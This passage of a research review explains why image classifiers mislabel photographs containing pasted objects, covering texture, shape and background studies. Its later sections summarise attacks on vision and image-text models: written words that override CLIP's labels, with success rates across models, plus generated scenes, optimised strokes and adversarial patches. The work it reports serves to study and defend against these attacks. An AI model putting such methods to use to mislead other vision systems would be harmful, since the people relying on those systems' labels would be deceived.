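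Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have the same shortage of dimensions. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Evidence for one class must count for or against some others, even if the network has learned no connection between them.

However, these overlaps aren't random. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns, such as "cat" being closer to "dog", in networks trained from different random starting points. In their small classifiers, attacks transferred to another model 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the models into the same arrangement. This makes an attribute harder to distinguish from an unrelated pair. A network short of dimensions may store stitching near teeth because they look somewhat alike, and several networks may do the same.

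Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, dispute the simple version of the hypothesis, in which superposition causes vulnerability and adversarial training reduces it. They measure superposition by first finding the share p of an autoencoder's total activity that each feature accounts for. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

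Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. For a layer with two neurons, that is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making networks more robust. This happened when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. When the task was harder or the network smaller, adversarial training reduced the number of features. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is presumably a hard task, so the ResNet18 result may fit this pattern. But if a network can gain both features and robustness, the number of features alone can't determine how vulnerable it is. Bereska and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two features lie along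 the diagonals between two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't interfere.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training discards features that small perturbations can disrupt. In a small model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training removed all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. This is unsurprising because the strong features were 30 times larger. By a rough calculation, the attack could change the input by about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take.

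All of these experiments used small perturbations, which can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up. A pasted baseball probably activates fewer features, but much more strongly. To test whether interference also explains the baseball's effect, an experimenter could measure superposition in a standard network and an adversarially trained one, then show both the same whale photographs with the same baseball pasted in. If the baseball raises the shark score through interference, the effect should be smaller in the network where the features for stitching and teeth overlap less. If both networks respond to a curved red line, the effect should remain in both.

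## Controlled experiments on local evidence, shape and background

Pasting a baseball into a photograph at once adds stitching, covers part of the sea and puts an unlikely object in the scene. Other researchers have changed one kind of information at a time across hundreds or thousands of images. They restricted a network to small pieces of each photograph, combined one object's shape with another's texture, or swapped the background. These experiments test more directly whether networks recognise objects from local features or from the whole scene.

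### Classifying photographs from small pieces

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that have to sum local evidence without regard to its arrangement. They started from ResNet-50 and narrowed many of its convolution windows from 3×3 to 1×1, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from a region at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The resulting BagNet scores each small piece of the photograph for every class and averages the scores. Each local score depends only on its own piece, which isn't true of InceptionV1 or an ordinary ResNet.

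A BagNet using 33-pixel pieces, each covering about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet test photographs. With 17-pixel pieces it managed 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compares BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 and reports 70.0% for 9-pixel pieces, 86.4% for 33-pixel pieces and 92.9% for ResNet-50. Limiting the network to 33-pixel pieces therefore almost doubled its errors, from 7.1% to 13.6%, but it could still classify most photographs without relating distant parts of an object, such as a fish's fin and tail.

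The pieces with the highest scores weren't always part of the object. For "tench", a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because many photographs show an angler holding up the catch. The 33-pixel BagNet and VGG16 also labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", and the pieces that most supported this label showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. This resembles a third-class paste, except that the cucumber was already in the photograph.

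BagNets show that local evidence is enough for most of ImageNet, but an ordinary network could still be using more than local evidence. Brendel and Bethge tested for this by hiding parts of photographs. If hiding a wheel lowers the "bicycle" logit by 3 and hiding the saddle lowers it by 2, hiding both should lower it by 5, provided the network treats them as separate evidence. They blanked out separate squares covering a quarter of each photograph, first one at a time and then all together, and measured how well the sum of the separate changes predicted the joint change. In VGG16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted very little. The interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks.

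The measure was a correlation, so it can miss some interactions. If hiding all the squares always had exactly half the expected effect, the correlation would still be perfect.

VGG16 also did well on photographs with a scrambled layout, with an accuracy of 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on versions that kept the textures but not the arrangement. People found the scrambled versions much harder to recognise. The scrambling program preserves textures by matching activity inside a network, so the test may be unusually easy for a network like VGG16. This method is well known not to work for ResNets and DenseNets, and Brendel and Bethge suggest that the stronger interactions in those networks may be the reason. VGG16 therefore seems similar to a BagNet, but these results are weaker evidence about later designs.

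### A cat with an elephant's skin

The local evidence in a small piece could be a texture, such as fur, or a small shape, such as an eye. To compare texture with shape, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, in which the shape comes from one class and the texture from another. They used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture and repaints it with the texture of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant".

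They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, the network that mistook the whale for a shark. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

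Geirhos and colleagues define texture broadly enough that a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture, although a single bottle has a shape. Their test therefore compares small repeated patterns with large outlines, and a row of red stitches would probably count as a texture.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped to predict the label, and the network chose the shape in 81% of the cue-conflict decisions. When they trained and tested networks on the repainted photographs, ResNet-50 reached a top-five accuracy of 79.0%. BagNets reached 48.9% with 33-pixel pieces and 10.0% with 9-pixel pieces, much further behind ResNet-50 than on ordinary photographs. So ResNet-50 can learn to use long-range shape when texture doesn't predict the label. Shape is less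 necessary on ordinary ImageNet, because small patterns already predict most labels.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion drawn from cue-conflict images. They point out that the texture in these images also carried colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across the image would therefore receive far more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

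An earlier experiment supports the objection about the background. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), researchers replaced the background of the cue-conflict images with white and gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned, and it also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area, so a larger object supplies relatively more texture. Enlarging a pasted baseball could likewise shift the balance of evidence toward texture.

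Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a three-by-three grid for global shape and a six-by-six grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second and choosing from written names instead of silhouettes.

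The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
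| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with text. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy on the six-by-six shuffle.

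Cue-conflict experiments measure which kind of evidence a network follows when two kinds disagree, while suppression experiments measure whether it can still recognise an object without one of them. Their results can therefore differ without either being wrong. Suppose a network gets 6 points of evidence from an object's texture and 4 from its shape, and recognises the object whenever the total is above 3. Given a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, it chooses "elephant" by 6 to 4, and it would follow texture in every such conflict. Yet it still recognises an ordinary cat with all the texture removed, because the shape supplies 4 points.

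The suppression results are also weaker evidence against a texture bias than the title suggests, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because it removes more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

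The six-by-six shuffle would also lower the accuracy of a network that ignores how parts are arranged. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel pieces lie entirely within one tile. The rest cross a cut, so they now combine unrelated parts of the image. With the three-by-three grid, whose tiles are about 75 pixels wide, roughly 45% of the pieces still fit within one tile. A BagNet should therefore do much better on the coarser shuffle, as the ResNet50 with basic training did. The ResNet50's fall to 27.6% on the finer shuffle doesn't show that it relates separate parts to each other, because the cuts had damaged the parts themselves.

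Much of the dispute, then, is about what to call a small pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would probably call a row of stitches a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would probably call it a local shape. Neither result implies that ResNet-50 depends mainly on an object's overall outline. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when the outline was cut into nine pieces and shuffled.

How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 architecture on other kinds of images and found that satellite and aerial images made it rely more on texture, and medical images more on colour. A pasted object that fools an ImageNet classifier because of its lines might have no effect on a network trained on skin lesions.

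### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers rely on the background. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them is mostly due to the background.

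A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was right 82.3% of the time with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. Other ImageNet networks had gaps of up to about 14 points. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points, and Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why these networks depended more on the background.

The same ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the unaltered photographs, so cutting out the object and pasting it onto another background of the same class lowered its accuracy by about 14 points. That is more than twice the drop caused by changing the class of the background. Some of the loss may come from mismatched lighting, an odd position in the scene or the rough edges of the cutout. Researchers who paste objects into photographs can't assume that the pasting itself has no effect on accuracy.

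Networks can also guess an object's class fairly well from the background alone. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on photographs with the objects removed, the networks classified 40–50% of test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of that accuracy may have come from the size of the removed area, which hints at the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background photographs correctly, apparently by using this clue.

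Carefully chosen backgrounds had much larger effects than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The best insect backgrounds produced the label "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects, but most backgrounds were far less effective. The 87.5% figure is therefore a worst-case result, like the finding that nearly every pair of similar classes has some patch that works on some photograph.

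Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of photographs. They counted a photograph if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because a random background can mislead the network, and the cutting and pasting may also cause errors.

More accurate ImageNet networks were better at identifying the class from the background alone, but they also did better when the background didn't match the object. Training can remove most of the dependence on background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone was about 15%, barely better than chance.

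### A pasted elephant and a monkey with a guitar

A pasted object can become misleading context for the other objects in a photograph. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. They tested object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object and label it. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. Its results for other objects also changed, including some that the elephant didn't overlap. It stopped detecting a cup and relabeled a chair as a couch.

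They then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs and compared the detector's boxes before and after pasting. With a fairly loose standard for a match, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6% of the positions. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only cases in which the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Covering the original objects evidently explains much of the effect, but not all.

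The remaining changes could come from how detectors filter overlapping boxes rather than from an understanding of the scene. Detectors usually discard a box if it overlaps a more confident one. If the pasted elephant covers part of a chair and lowers the chair's score, the detector may keep an overlapping couch box it would otherwise have discarded, and that can change which other boxes it keeps. A classifier that gives one label per image has no such step, so these rates don't apply to the whale example.

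Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of the errors come from mixing the features of neighbouring objects. In one example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't correct the label, but when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Random noise doesn't depict a scene, so this last error shows, though only in one photograph, that pixels outside the box can affect a label without supplying context in the ordinary sense.

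In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. The network then identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. Context seems to have caused both errors. The researchers suggest that the network had seen people with instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar. In their opinion paper *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) use the picture as an example of oversensitivity to context.

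Like the cat that changed an envelope's label to carton, the guitar belongs to neither the original class nor the predicted one, and the proposed explanation is again context. But Wang and colleagues present the picture as an illustration and give no success rate. Pasting a motorbike or a bicycle also changed the monkey's label to person. People use all three objects, which fits the explanation from context. But all three also cover part of the monkey, so they may have hidden the parts that distinguish it from a person. Pasting a log over the same area would help separate these explanations, because it would hide the same parts without suggesting a person.

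### Newer networks in mismatched scenes

The 2020 background experiments used only convolutional networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including transformers and networks trained on images and text. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps with an image generator, and pasted in objects from 918 classes.

Bersch and colleagues measured the mismatch between an object and a background by comparing the object's class with the class of the object they had removed from that background. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of last-layer weights, so classes are close if the same detectors count toward both. They averaged these distances over ten networks. A shark would presumably match a whale's background more closely than a teapot would.

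In all 35 networks, accuracy tended to fall as the distance increased, and was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. The decline remained after controlling for the object's size and position, and for visible edges around it. This is roughly what we would expect if the networks add up evidence from across the image. If the sea behind a whale also counts toward "great white shark", it helps the network recognise a pasted shark but competes with the evidence for a pasted teapot.

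On some backgrounds, especially scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. The decline also depended on how the researchers measured distance, and the pattern was different when they used WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. The networks were responding to visual similarity between classes, which only partly matches how people would judge whether an object belongs in a scene.

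Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Putting an object on a plain or noisy background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photograph. With the object removed, six representative networks still picked its exact class out of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one.

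The researchers examined one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to see how the background causes errors. This network combines information from image patches into a single summary, which determines the label. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately to see which class that patch supported. In some errors, many patches supported the correct class but the summary did not. The correct class was still among the summary's top five in 98.7% of these cases, so the background had only narrowly outweighed the object.

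However, most of the decline in accuracy as the mismatch grew came from an increase in errors where few patches supported the correct object. Each patch in a transformer can use information from the whole image, so an unsuitable background may weaken the evidence for the object before the network combines evidence across patches. If so, adding up fixed scores for an object and its surroundings would be a poor description of this network. Bersch and colleagues don't know whether the same happens in convolutional networks.

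### Why the choice between local features and context is a matter of degree

The contrast between local features and global context combines two questions. One is whether the evidence comes from the object or its surroundings. The other is how far apart details can be for the network to combine them. The fingers around a tench are local evidence from the surroundings, since a 33-pixel piece is enough to detect them. The position of a car's windows above its wheels is evidence from the object, but a network has to compare separate parts to use it. A network can therefore rely on local features and context at the same time, as a BagNet does when it recognises a tench by an angler's fingers.

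The object usually affects an image's classification more than the background does. Current networks lose 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy without a natural background, and recognise only about 13% of photographs from the background alone. But a badly matched background can lower accuracy by a further 9 to 19 points compared with a suitable one, so the background determines the label for a substantial minority of images.

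Small image patches contain most of the information a network needs to classify ImageNet images, and VGG16 seems to use little else. Deeper networks combine information from parts of the image that are farther apart, and ResNet-50 learns to use outlines when small patterns stop being informative. Only BagNets are limited to local evidence by design. How much other networks rely on it depends on their architecture and training. In the 2025 tests, changing only the training made one ResNet-50 much less sensitive to damaged local shapes.

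These averages don't show which kind of evidence decided the label of a particular copy-paste image. In the worked example, the whale led the shark by only 2 points. A sea background that favoured the shark by more than that would have changed the label without any stitching, even in a network that relies mostly on the animal.

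## Pasted objects and pasted words in transformers and image-text models

The researchers who pasted objects into photographs of whales, corridors and bees tested convolutional networks designed before 2020. Many newer models are transformers, and many learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have tried to fool these models with written words, generated scenes, drawn strokes and optimised patches. Some of these tests are more like the baseball test than others.

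### How a vision transformer and CLIP label an image

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, from which it later computes the label. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how information reaches the class token. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head gives the tokens weights that add up to one, multiplies each token's list by a matrix, and adds the weighted results to the class token. Heads update the other tokens in the same way. Between these steps, neurons process each token separately.

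Any patch can therefore affect the class token in a single step, wherever it is in the picture. Its influence also depends on its content, so a pasted object can count for much more or much less than its share of the area. Suppose a photograph has 49 patches. If a head scores them all equally, each gets about 2% of the attention, as in average pooling. If one patch scores 3 points higher than the others, the softmax function gives it e³/(e³ + 48), or about 30%.

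CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, an experimenter writes each class into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the image. For example, let "clock" be the direction (1, 0) and "taxi" the direction (0, 1). A photograph encoded as (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8 to "clock" and 0.6 to "taxi". If something in the picture adds 2 to the second number, the similarities become 0.62 and 0.78, and the label changes to "taxi".

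The image encoder can be a transformer or a convolutional network, so a result for CLIP isn't always a result for transformers.

### Written words that override the object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP respond to the same concept in several forms. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. If a word can activate the same neuron as an object, writing the word on a picture might be enough to change the label CLIP gives it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. In one demonstration, also described by The Decoder, CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" when the picture included a handwritten note with that word.

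To measure success rates, they printed a piece of text eight times, at fixed positions, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then classified the photographs with a layer of weights trained on CLIP's features. An attack succeeded if the target became the most likely class, not counting photographs that already had that label.

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
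| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time. They are stronger than typical cases because Goh and colleagues found the texts by looking for neurons sensitive to writing and by trying short class names.

The baseball's stitching is a visual attribute that looks somewhat like a shark's mouth, but the written word "shark" is a symbol that doesn't look like any part of a shark. CLIP could only have learned the connection between the word and the animal from pictures and their captions. A typographic attack therefore tests whether a model recognises writing and gives it more weight than the object, but it can't show which visual parts the model uses to recognise sharks. It is also closer to a target-class paste than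 to a third-class paste, because the picture contains the target's name.

The dollar signs are the closest equivalent to the baseball, since they are neither a piggy bank nor the name of one. OpenAI traces their effect to a "finance" neuron that responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks. The feature they share is their connection with money, which is not visual.

An experimenter could change one letter to test whether CLIP responds to a pasted word as a symbol or as a set of strokes. "Stark" has most of the strokes of "shark" but a different meaning, so it should not have the same effect if CLIP responds to the word as a symbol. Spelling may still matter in some cases. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They call such neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially in one form, here spelling, and then extend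 to unrelated things. They couldn't rule out that the overlap was a coincidence.

### Handwritten notes beside real objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested typographic attacks on a much wider range of models. They photographed 1,162 scenes of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a second version of each photograph by covering the word with the note's colour. Both versions show the same note in the same place, so the difference in accuracy comes from the word rather than the note itself.

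Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50, trained by OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, trained by OpenAI | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, trained on CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 |
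| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-style models. OpenAI's original CLIP models scored below 50%, which, with only two options, means they chose the word over the object in most photographs. Larger notes had a stronger effect.

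The effect persisted when transformers replaced convolutional networks. Among OpenAI's CLIP models, the transformers averaged 43.6% and the ResNets 35.8%. Training data made a bigger difference. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on different sets of captioned images, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%.

LLaVA passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which then answers questions. All the LLaVA versions in the test use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder. That encoder got only 33.9% right on its own, but the largest LLaVA version got 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain a lot of information about the object, even when it matches the phrase for the word more closely than the phrase for the object. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model can partly compensate for a vulnerable encoder. In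 a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a less vulnerable one brought no clear improvement.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't cover the newest systems. The models also had only two answers to choose from when asked what was depicted. A model that could reply "a clock with a note that says taxi" might make fewer mistakes.

### The attention heads that carry written words

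Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP's transformers that make typographic attacks work. They first trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy on the object improved gradually with each layer, while accuracy on the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and was over 99% at the end.

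They then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored much higher than the rest. They switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on attacked photographs, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by 1%. At most 10.1% of a model's heads stayed off. This raised accuracy by up to 22% on a set of ImageNet photographs with misleading words.

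Hufe and colleagues also changed these heads' attention patterns. The word had less effect on the label when they made the class token attend more to itself and less to the patches, and more effect when they did the reverse. This is much stronger causal evidence than the igloo experiment provided, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism directly and left the picture alone.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without using class labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder-like network that keeps each head's activity separate, and gave each of its entries two scores, one of which is the average similarity between the pictures that activate the entry. Entries for objects respond to pictures that look alike, such as Siamese cats, while entries for words respond to very different scenes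 that contain similar writing. So, as with the Monosemanticity Score, the pictures behind a low score can still have something in common.

The other score measures whether an entry's activity depends on the patches with text. If extra attention to a text patch would raise the entry's activity by 0.6 on average, and extra attention to any other patch would raise it by 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Liu and colleagues used these scores to select heads, then shifted those heads' attention away from the patches. This improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most about 1%. In a refinement, they suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

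*Dyslexify* and the later work both suggest that CLIP processes written words partly in separate heads, which it hardly needs for recognising ordinary objects. A successful typographic attack therefore reveals little about how CLIP recognises those objects. If a pasted baseball made CLIP label an image as a shark, switching off the word-processing heads probably wouldn't prevent the error. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses typographic attacks using autoencoders trained on the combined activity of each layer rather than on individual heads.

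### Scenes generated from a neuron's concepts

Gandelsman and colleagues studied unrelated objects instead of words. They wanted to know what individual neurons in a CLIP transformer contribute to its output. Most of a neuron's influence doesn't reach the output directly but passes through later attention heads. For each later head, they computed

(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …) × (a fixed direction)

where p is the neuron's activity at each token and a is the head's attention to that token. They added up the results for all later heads and called the total the neuron's second-order effect. If the attention were equal everywhere, the part in brackets would be a plain average, as in the calculation for the whale and the baseball.

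For each neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction described it well. CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate each direction as a sum of a few text descriptions. The descriptions for one neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht. This neuron seems to be polysemantic, like many neurons in convolutional networks.

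They then used these descriptions to create images that CLIP would mislabel. To make CLIP label a picture of a dog as "deer", for example, they chose the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two classes apart and collected the words most strongly tied to them. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined a dog with some of these words, and an image generator drew the scenes. They filtered out synonyms of the target class, then checked the images by hand and removed any that showed the target class or lacked the intended object.

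The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes.

| Object shown → wrong label | Words from relevant neurons | Words from random neurons | Words chosen by similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
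| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column, which is the most useful comparison, uses the words that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the difference between the classes, without using any neurons. Using the neurons gave better results, most clearly for dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the results varied so much over three repetitions that the advantage may be due to chance.

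The success rates are low for a choice between two classes, and would presumably be lower still with 1,000 classes, since the target class would have to outscore all the others. The cause of the wrong label is also harder to identify than with a pasted object, because the generator draws the whole scene and may change the dog's shape or put the dog where deer usually live. Heatmaps of some examples show the added objects contributing most to the wrong label. A stronger test would be to cut out one of those objects and paste it into ordinary photographs of dogs.

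Gandelsman and colleagues also point out that CLIP stores much of its information redundantly, so removing one neuron often has little visible effect. If an experimenter held the suspected igloo neuron at its original level and the label stayed wrong, the neuron might still have contributed to the error, because other neurons could be enough to produce it.

### Drawn strokes

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) fooled classifiers with a few thin black curves. Unlike a pasted baseball, the curves were optimised by a program that adjusted their control points by gradient descent to lower the correct class's score. Once the label changed, the program made the drawing smaller. During the search, it also moved and distorted the curves at random so that they would still work when people copied them inexactly.

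Researchers tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, each on 400 correctly classified photographs, with 101 possible classes. Twenty people then copied the successful drawings by hand.

| Network and number of curves | Errors with the computer's drawing | Errors with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one curve | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50, three curves | 247 | 208 |
| ViT-B/32, one curve | 53 | 35 |
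| ViT-B/32, three curves | 171 | 131 |

The transformer was somewhat harder to fool, but the networks also differed in their earlier training, so architecture may not be the reason. Drawings made for one network fooled the other less than 30% of the time, so the two evidently make different mistakes, even when both are vulnerable to the same kind of strokes.

Some drawings suggested rules that people could describe. Three small circles on a helicopter made ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane, and one line on a wrench made it classify the wrench as an umbrella. Nara and Matsui drew similar marks on other photographs without optimising them again, and these also caused misclassifications. This resembles replacing an optimised patch containing coloured circles with a real traffic light. They show successful examples but don't give a success rate for the rules.

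A rule can predict an error without explaining it. One drawing made the network label a crab "ant". A heatmap suggested that the strokes hid the part of the crab the network had relied on and left visible a leg that looked like an ant's. The drawing therefore seems to have worked by removing evidence for the crab, though a person might look for something ant-like in the strokes.

### Where optimised patches do most harm

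*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* presents PatchMap, a collection of results from moving optimised patches across ImageNet photographs, which shows that a patch's success depends heavily on its position. A 50-pixel patch aimed at "plate" fooled ResNet-50 in 39% of photographs when placed at random, but 84% of photographs had at least one position where it worked. Even at 10 pixels wide, covering 0.2% of the picture, the patch had a successful position in 69% of photographs. The 84% and 69% figures are worst cases, since each photograph offered thousands of positions.

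The researchers also used a second network to find the object and placed the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. For the 50-pixel "plate" patch, this raised the success rate on four ordinary networks by an average of about 6.5 percentage points over random placement. The paper gives 8 points, but its table supports the smaller figure. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the increase could have come from hiding the object rather than adding evidence for "plate". All the networks in the study were convolutional, and a version of PatchMap with transformers was still to come.

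Optimised patches can fool transformers. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared pictures that made a CLIP transformer label people "zebra", "giraffe" or "frisbee", often with high confidence. The optimisation only pushed the image's features away from those of a person, without imitating any other object. The label "zebra" is therefore not evidence that the patch contains stripes, and the result can't show whether a natural object would have a similar effect.

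### The third-class test on current models

A brief search found no study that repeats the third-class test on current image-text models by pasting a natural object into real photographs and checking whether the model names something that isn't there. The closest results, from generated scenes and written words, make it plausible that an unrelated object could mislead a CLIP transformer, but they don't show how often a small pasted photograph would do so.

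Chat models would allow a cleaner version of the test, because they don't have to give one label per image. Describing the altered whale photograph as "a whale and a baseball" would be correct, while reporting a shark would be a mistake that a limited list of classes couldn't explain. Asking the model to choose between "grey whale" and "great white shark" would probably detect smaller effects, but it might then choose the shark just because the ball hides part of the whale.

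## Other explanations of a changed label and the controls that separate them

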